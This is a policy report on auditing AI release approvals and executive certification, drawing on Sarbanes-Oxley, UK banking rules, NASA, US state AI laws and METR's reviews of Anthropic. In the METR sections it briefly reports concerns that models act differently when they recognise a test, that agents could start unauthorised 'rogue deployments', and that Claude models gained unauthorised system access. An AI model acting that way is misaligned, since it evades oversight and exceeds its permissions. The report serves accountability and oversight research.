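| Consequence | Civil action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if wilful | Repayment of bonuses and share profits from the 12 months after the faulty report |

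An executive who never asked questions may not have committed a crime under section 906, because he may not have known that the report was wrong. Section 302 partly closes this gap. Signers must state that they designed controls to ensure that people inside the company tell them important information, and that they evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report. An executive whom nobody told about a loss can truthfully say he didn't know of it, but he may have trouble defending his statement about the controls. The SEC's rule under section 302 also requires the company itself to maintain and regularly evaluate such controls, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

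An AI certificate could apply this idea by having the signer state that they have checked, within the last 90 days, that failed tests reach the safety committee. The same section also requires signers to have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. A similar rule for an AI developer would require signers to disclose every known attempt to get a model past its reviewers, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

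Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is useful because the penalty grows with what the executive gained. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that executives may have to repay the money even if someone else committed the misconduct. An AI developer could add a similar term for launch bonuses to its executives' contracts without waiting for a law.

### Senior managers in Britain and flight readiness at NASA

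Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, reaches the executive by another route. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which the regulators hold. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulators can take action against the manager for failing to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken. They have to prove the failure, but they don't have to prove that the manager knew about the breach. (The regime also has a "certification" part, but there the employer certifies that certain staff are fit for their jobs.)

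One case under these rules resembles an AI release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main bank regulators, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to manage the supplier that ran the platform, and that he had accepted inadequate assurances from the supplier that it was ready.

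NASA's flight-readiness certificates are similar to a certificate for a single AI release. The one for Challenger's boosters omitted the faulty seals, but the process worked better in June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, gave a "no-go" at the flight readiness review because they wanted some foam on the fuel tank redesigned first. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. They did not appeal, because they thought the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely, though that doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But he knew about their objections when he accepted the risk, and nobody had to pretend to agree for the launch to go ahead. An AI developer's certificate should likewise include a place to record a refusal.

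### Whether signing changed behaviour

In June 2002, shortly before Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 of the largest American companies to certify their companies' accounts under oath, most of them by 14 August. In *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem compared the stock market's response to companies that certified and companies that did not, and found no significant effect. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied only the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their share prices rose unusually when they certified, with larger rises at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to assess.

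Both results could be right, because investors learn more from a signature when they can see less for themselves. AI developers resemble the opaque banks in this respect. But the order mostly covered accounts the companies had already filed, so it was a poor test of whether people work more carefully when they know their boss will have to sign.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) studied American companies' accounts from 1987 to 2005. Companies increasingly used accounting estimates to flatter their profits until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, then did so less. After the Act, they relied more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, for the same purpose. The Act changed many things at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of executive certification. It does suggest that if executives at AI developers had to certify that every required review was finished,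 some might try to reduce the number of required reviews.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses at the time, although their executives were signing statements about those controls. In a follow-up with Biyu Wu (2015), they found no evidence that companies that had not disclosed were more likely to face penalties. Lawsuits and management departures after a correction were more common at companies that had disclosed their weaknesses, which gave executives who noticed the pattern a reason not to disclose.

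In 2020, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the senior managers rules had a positive effect on behaviour. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator. Together, the studies modestly support the idea that personal duties change what executives do, but none of them concerns AI.

### What the law makes AI developers sign

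As of November 2026, no American law appears to require a named executive to certify an AI launch. Existing laws punish companies, rather than executives, for false statements. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies name the people who approve releases or risk reports, but an approval is a decision rather than a certification, and neither policy sets a personal penalty for a false statement.

California's SB 53 (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12) prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not make such a statement about its compliance with its own safety framework. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

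Suppose Northmere is large enough for this rule, and Heron's system card falsely claims that testers had checked the released model's safeguards. The employee who wrote the claim may have honestly relied on the approval register, but a court might find it unreasonable that nobody had compared the two files. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation, and the state's attorney general enforces the law. Northmere would pay any fine, and the rule doesn't require a named person to sign the claim.

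A $1 million penalty is less than 18 hours' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while amending the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same ban and the same exception, with penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version apparently covered only statements that the developer "knowingly" made, according to National Law Review, but a careless falsehood can also violate the final version. Developers must also give the state the names of three contacts who will answer inquiries, but these contacts don't have to vouch for anything.

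New York could go further without a new law. The office that will enforce the RAISE Act is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires personal signatures for cybersecurity. Since 2023, a bank's or insurer's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security have had to sign a yearly notice stating whether the company materially complied with the department's rules and, if it did not, where it fell short. The Act lets the new office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". This might be broad enough to include a signed certificate, though a developer could challenge that requirement in court.

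From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit and the lead auditor to sign the report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Signing gives the auditor a personal stake in the report, but the requirement doesn't give the executive who approved a launch a similar stake in what they told the auditor.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to disclose how they manage risk while giving government the power to verify their claims. A personal certificate would fit this approach fairly well, because it would give the government a short list of claims to verify and a person to question about them.

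The federal proposals also put their main duties on companies. Anthropic's draft bill would require tests, public reports and regular outside reviews, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists no executive certificate among the bill's duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block models. DLA Piper (2026) describes a third draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers. The Anthropic and Senate drafts would also override at least some state AI laws, so Congress could remove the existing liability for false statements without replacing it. All three are early drafts and could change.

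### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who makes final release decisions unless he delegates them, did not sign.

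The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. All of these would help an auditor of release approvals, and the board committee would be a natural recipient for a certificate. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method.

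Industry leaders signed the White House's four-point AI accord by name, as they would a personal certification, but they were promising future conduct by their companies rather than attesting to facts about a release. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the central promise, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The accord has no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

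The signatures still have some value. Zuckerberg or Amodei would be embarrassed to have no outside auditor a year from now, and journalists know whom to ask. The accord could also lead indirectly to legal liability. Breaking a promise is not necessarily lying, but a company that falsely announces it has put the accord's controls in place may violate SB 53, which prohibits false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

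Next September, each signatory could replace the promise with a signed certificate stating, for example, that a named auditor tested the controls on a named model, delivered a report on a given date, and found the listed problems. Anyone with access to the report could then check the certificate against it.

### Whether certificates would work at an AI developer

A certificate is useful only if the signer can find out whether it is true. This seems realistic for major releases, because there are only a few a year and a CEO can ask to see the finished reports and the matching hashes. A CEO couldn't realistically check the thousands of small changes a company makes each year, so it makes more sense for the CEO to certify major releases, and to certify once a quarter that the controls over small changes work.

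The penalty also has to be credible. Section 906 allows a prison sentence of up to 20 years, but prosecutors have to convince a jury that the signer knew the certificate was false. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud, and some of them testified that he had known about it, but the jury acquitted him in 2005. One of the five, Weston Smith, had admitted to false certification and went to prison. A smaller penalty that is easier to impose, such as losing a year's bonus after a false certificate, might influence an executive more than a prison sentence he doesn't expect to serve.

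HealthSouth also shows the danger of relying on subordinates. A CEO who has to certify a release will usually ask the heads of testing, security and engineering to sign sub-certificates for their own parts, which is sensible because they know the facts. But the head of testing may ask her team leads to sign as well, until everyone is relying on someone else and nobody has read the test report. The chance of an error also grows with the number of sub-certificates. If a certificate rests on 12 of them and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 12 are right is only about 78% (0.98^12). To limit these risks, each person should sign only for facts they have checked directly, and the CEO should personally check at least the most important fact.

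Some employees will worry, with reason, that sub-certificates exist to give the company someone to blame. A company could make a junior "release officer" sign everything, ignore his warnings and dismiss him after an accident. The best protection is to require the main signature from whoever approves the release, so that the person who certifies the facts can also stop the launch. Anyone more junior should be free to refuse to sign or to add an exception, and refusals should go to the auditor as well as to the boss. People could still be pressured to sign, but whoever pressured them would be taking a greater risk.

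Certificates may also make executives too cautious. Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter (2010) found that American companies invested less and held more cash after Sarbanes-Oxley than comparable companies in Britain and Canada. They studied the whole Act, so the signatures may have contributed little to these differences. At an AI developer, a nervous signer might delay a security fix because one report has the wrong date. Too much caution could therefore make customers less safe and cost the company money.

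The certificate can reduce this problem if it is limited to facts and the signer can list exceptions. Nobody should fear signing "All required reviews have finished except the second biology test" if it is true. The company then has to decide openly whether its policy allows a launch without that test. But if the law or the public punishes disclosed exceptions more than concealed ones, as seems to have happened with weak accounting controls, executives will stop listing them. Regulators should therefore treat disclosed exceptions more leniently.

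### How an auditor tests what the signer relied on

An auditor who finds that a certificate was true still needs to know whether the signer had any basis for it. If the staff are good, an executive who signs without checking their work will usually be right, but will not catch their mistakes.

For each statement, the auditor asks the signer what he or she relied on, then gets that evidence from the original system. Suppose Northmere's CEO certifies the next model at 09:00 and says he relied on the safeguards report and a sub-certificate from the head of testing. The access log shows that he opened the 140-page report at 08:57. The sub-certificate is dated the previous day and reads, "We expect all tests to be complete by launch."

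The three-minute visit doesn't prove that he was careless, because that may be enough time to check a completion date and a hash on the first page. The sub-certificate is a bigger problem, because it was a forecast that the tests would finish and he used it to certify that they had. Even if the tests did finish overnight, he had no evidence of that when he signed. The auditor should report that the certificate was true and that the signer had no adequate basis for it.

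The auditor should then talk to the head of testing without the CEO present, and ask whether she checked the test log herself or relied on someone else, and whether anyone asked her to change the wording. The auditor should also read earlier drafts of the sub-certificate and find out why any exceptions were removed. An exception may have been removed because someone fixed the problem, in which case there will be a test result to show it, or because someone persuaded her to drop it.

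An auditor can also look at how signers behave over a year. If the CEO has certified 12 releases without asking a question, sending back a sub-certificate or listing an exception, the CEO's staff may be excellent, but the auditor should still choose several of the 12 certificates and recheck every statement in them. Sarbanes-Oxley makes it unlawful for an officer to mislead the accountants who audit a company's financial statements. A developer could put the same rule in its executives' contracts, so that executives who lied to the auditor about what they had read would lose their jobs.

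Evidence of what the signer relied on may also matter in court. In California and New York, a developer that made a false statement can defend itself by showing that it acted reasonably and in good faith. A file showing that the CEO asked for the hashes, received them and noticed nothing wrong would support that defence. Records showing only that the CEO had a forecast and opened the report for three minutes would not help much.

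## What these audits have established and how much they can assure

An auditor with enough access could check everything from the approver's letter of appointment to the hash of the released model, but few outsiders have had that access. The most informative published results come from Anthropic's review of its own compliance and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

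In October 2024, about a year after adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported on how well it had followed it. In Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company described this as its first such review and said it had found a small number of lapses. Anthropic lists four on its policy page:

- It finished a set of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
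- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without amending the policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one risk area, the tests were not designed to establish a required safety margin for further growth in the model.

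Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to believe of the three-day delay, which the company says it used to improve the tests. The missing techniques matter more for release approvals. If a test doesn't bring out enough of what a model can do, the model may appear to fall below a threshold it has crossed, and whoever approves the release will rely on the wrong result. Anthropic thought this unlikely and said its internal report had disclosed that the techniques were missing.

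The company responded to three of the four lapses by changing the policy. It doubled the testing interval to six months, clarified the rule on placeholder tasks and noted that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. Some of this was sensible, since a deadline shouldn't force staff to rush a test. But a company that amends every rule it breaks can improve its compliance record without changing its practices, so an auditor should report the old rule, the lapse and the amendment together.

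None of the four lapses concerns who approved a release or whether approval came before launch. The reviewers may have checked these points and found nothing wrong, or they may not have checked them. Anthropic published the failures but didn't list the controls that passed.

Anthropic's public log of policy changes lists no further lapses up to 26 May 2026. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance, but Anthropic says only that it "may" tell the public about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. The lack of further lapses in the log is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

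An outsider's forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, alleges one later breach, arguing that the company published its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview late. Version 3.0 apparently required an analysis within 30 days of some internal deployments. The allegation depends on one reader's interpretation of the rule, and to check it an auditor would need to know when staff first got the model and how Anthropic classified it. In version 3.4, the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The auditor would now also need the date of that determination, and a company that was slow to make it would have longer to publish.

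Version 3.4 also provides for a review that would come close to an audit of release approvals. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check, for example, whether the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved each Risk Report and how soon the board received it. The review does not focus on whether their judgement of the risk was right. Anthropic does not appear to have published a result yet.

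### What METR saw and what it took on trust

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

METR read the unredacted report, a review of it by another Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. It also compared the public and confidential versions and found the redactions justified on balance.

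An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor, and METR says Anthropic's revisions addressed many of the original issues. Anthropic wrote that it largely agreed with METR and its own internal reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and it published the report without waiting for consensus. Publishing this way is good practice because readers can see where the parties still disagree.

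METR took some things on trust. It asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions METR's conclusion depended on, then followed up on some of the answers in writing and on calls. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's responses, so outsiders can't check them. METR might not have noticed if an employee had given a wrong answer in good faith.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. But its review appeared five months after Anthropic released Opus 4, too late to affect that launch. The review also assessed the argument about risk rather than the approval.

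In March 2026, METR (2026) published a similar review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak and worried that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but it can't justify the decision to release it, because the record didn't exist at launch.

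METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

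The miscounted answer is a small error, but an audit of sign-offs alone would probably have missed it, because the required executives can approve a report on schedule without anyone having checked its numbers. METR could look beyond sign-offs. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also shared a confidential supplement containing the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants and an internal review of the report.

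The widest outside review of 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR also drew on a separate exercise with testers embedded at Anthropic. It concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR deliberately assessed the companies at a point in time instead of tying the review to public releases.

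None of these reviews traced a release approval. OpenAI has agreed to let outside evaluators examine its models and safeguards, but they would need a wider brief to examine who approved a launch. Anthropic has announced plans for METR to review three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If METR asks, that review could show whether someone approved the tests involved.

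### How much assurance each level gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company says. The paper's cost figures are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access to the company's decisions | What the auditor can find | What the auditor may miss |
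|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Release checklists, escalation logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
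| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous access; several million dollars a year | Any decision or process, and safety-related internal messages as staff write them | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, as far as the technology can detect it | Entirely new ways of cheating; compromised hardware |

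An audit of sign-off records belongs mainly at AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor can learn who was supposed to approve a release and hear from staff that those people did. Checking what staff say requires decision records, which auditors typically get at AAL-2. In the paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

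An auditor who reads only the sign-offs can support the part of an AAL-2 claim that concerns the release gate, but not the whole claim, because auditors at that level also rerun a sample of the tests and verify that the model they examined is the one in use. METR's 2025 review is hard to place because it involved more confidential material than AAL-1 audits typically do but relied partly on the company's own answers, as AAL-1 audits do.

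Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible. For AAL-3, auditors would need monitoring that detects changes in every model. They would also have to track a company's computing power closely enough to notice an undisclosed training run, using records whose origin they could prove cryptographically. For AAL-4, they would need tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure and ways to check that nobody had altered the chips. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

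Parts of AAL-3 need no new technology, however. An auditor could already attend the safety committee's meetings and receive a copy of each approval within the hour. This would make backdating much harder and let the auditor hear objections left out of the minutes, though it would not detect a hidden training run.

### Wording the conclusion

In the paper's example for AAL-1, the auditors write that they "found no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, and specify that they spent three weeks and used only the developer's programming interface. At AAL-2, they write "confirmed" instead. The difference matters because even an auditor who barely looked can truthfully report finding no evidence. Auditors who report a negative conclusion should therefore always state where they looked and for how long.

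Three opinions on Northmere, the invented developer, show how the wording should change with the evidence. The first covers design only:

> We examined version 3 of Northmere's safety framework and its release procedure as they stood on 30 June 2026. If staff follow them, a model with a high capability for cyberattacks should not reach outside users before the required reviews finish. The one weakness we found is that nothing stops the servers from loading a model file that has no finished safeguards report. We did not test whether staff followed the procedure.

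The auditor could write this opinion after reading the documents and interviewing a few people. It doesn't establish that Northmere reviewed any model. If the company quotes the opinion publicly, it should be required to include the last sentence.

The second opinion covers a sample:

> We traced 6 of the 20 models that Northmere released to outside users in the year to 30 June 2026, choosing those that seemed most likely to have problems. For five, an authorised person approved the release, and every required review finished before the first outside access and covered the released version. Northmere released the sixth, Heron, without a finished safeguards report on the released version. We give no opinion on the other 14 models. We assumed that Northmere had not deliberately falsified its records.

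This finding covers only six of Northmere's 20 models. The auditor knows nothing about the other 14, and can't use the sample to estimate how they were approved because it was made up of the riskiest-looking models. Summarizing the finding as "Northmere approved its releases properly, with one exception" would mislead readers, who would take it to cover all 20.

The third covers every release in the period:

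We compared Northmere's approval register with its deployment logs, feature flags and partners' records for the year to 30 June 2026, and found 20 models that it had released to outside users. We traced all 20 and, in our opinion, Northmere followed the framework then in force for 19 of them. It released the other, Heron, twice without a required review, to a partner on 11 June and to the public on 16 June. We did not examine access by Northmere's own staff. We would not have detected a model that someone handed to an outsider without using Northmere's systems, or records that several employees had falsified together.

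Only the completeness test lets the auditor give an opinion on every release. If Northmere had withheld its partners' records, the opinion could have covered only models on Northmere's own servers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. At a minimum, the opinion should name the records the company withheld, because otherwise a company could get a cleaner opinion by refusing access.

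### Where an audit of records can go wrong

Equifax's documents were reassuring while the company left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and an AI developer's approvals could be just as misleading. A committee may approve a filter that worked in testing but fails against real attackers. An auditor can reduce this danger by testing some of the controls described in the documents, for example by attacking the live filter for a week. Gomez and colleagues rate audits that combine governance, systems and models as the most resilient, because checks at one level can catch failures at another. Such audits are also among the most expensive, so a developer could reserve them for its most dangerous models.

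Accurate findings can still mislead if they cover only part of the company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this "portfolio blindness". For example, an auditor confirms that the flagship model went through every review, even though a version customised for one customer, or an internal tool with wider permissions, went through none. Auditors can avoid this by choosing what to audit from a full list of models and versions, and by stating in their opinion which ones they left out.

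People can also stage records for the auditor. A committee that expects an audit might add a mild objection and a polite reply to every set of minutes. The documents would be genuine and correctly dated, so neither hashes nor timestamps would reveal the staging. Unannounced requests and records from outside the approvers' control make staging harder, but an employee who attended the meeting may be the best source.

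Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously and choose between recipients. The company also promises to share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice that it describes a check nobody carried out. This safeguard takes little effort, but it works only if people speak up. An auditor should therefore read the complaints and what the company did about each one.

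Auditors can depend on a company for access as well as fees, and may soften their findings to keep either. METR says its work relies on strong working relationships with developers. In its four-company review, it let companies withdraw silently before they approved the use of their confidential information. It also let them redact details, and didn't always mention the redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing these compromises. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

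Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-2, they also want auditors to earn revenue from several sources. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. These rules would also help an auditor appointed under the White House accord. They don't fully solve the problem of access, because a company can still decline to invite a critical reviewer back. A law guaranteeing access would help more.

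An audit is also of little use if the policy is so vague that the company can do whatever it judges appropriate, because the auditor then can't report a breach. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, predicts that some readers will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Flexibility can still be useful, since a bad rule can waste effort that would have made the model safer.

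The auditor should classify each commitment as met, breached or untestable, and publish the number in each category. Suppose a framework has 40 commitments and 25 are untestable. "We found no breaches" would sound like praise for the whole framework, but it would cover only 15 commitments. If the number of untestable commitments rises with each revision, the board should ask why.

### How long a finding lasts

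The finding that Northmere bypassed a review of Heron in June 2026 will remain true, but any conclusion a reader draws from it about the next release will become outdated. METR's May 2026 review, for instance, covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. Anthropic had announced the significantly more capable Mythos Preview a month earlier, so METR's conclusion already did not cover the company's strongest announced model when it was published.

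Findings about governance may outlast findings about models, as Gomez and colleagues argue, but policies can also change quickly. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and replaced versions 3.1 and 3.2 after 27 days each. An auditor who began a three-month audit the day version 3.0 took effect would have finished with version 3.2 in force. Anthropic publishes comparisons between many of its versions, so the auditor could update a design opinion by examining only the changes.

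The annual independent audits that Illinois's SB 315 will require from 2028 suit appointments, charters and the design of the process, but at one major release every 110 days, about three more models could go out before the auditor returned. Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency to what the auditor is checking. For release approvals, a reasonable schedule would be:

- **Every year**, review the design of the process and who holds each power.
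- **After each major release**, trace that release within a few weeks, while people still remember the decision.
- **Every day**, have software compare the models on the servers with the approval register and alert the auditor to any mismatch.

More frequent audits leave less time for reviewing to safety staff, who must spend more time answering auditors' questions. Automating the daily comparison and limiting full traces to major releases would reduce the time audits take from them.

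Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's certification should lapse or be downgraded when something material changes. They acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a change in a model's capability must be to count as material. This is easier to settle for an audit of approvals, because the auditor can list in the opinion the events that will end its validity, such as a new version of the policy, a new approver, or a kind of release the procedure did not cover.
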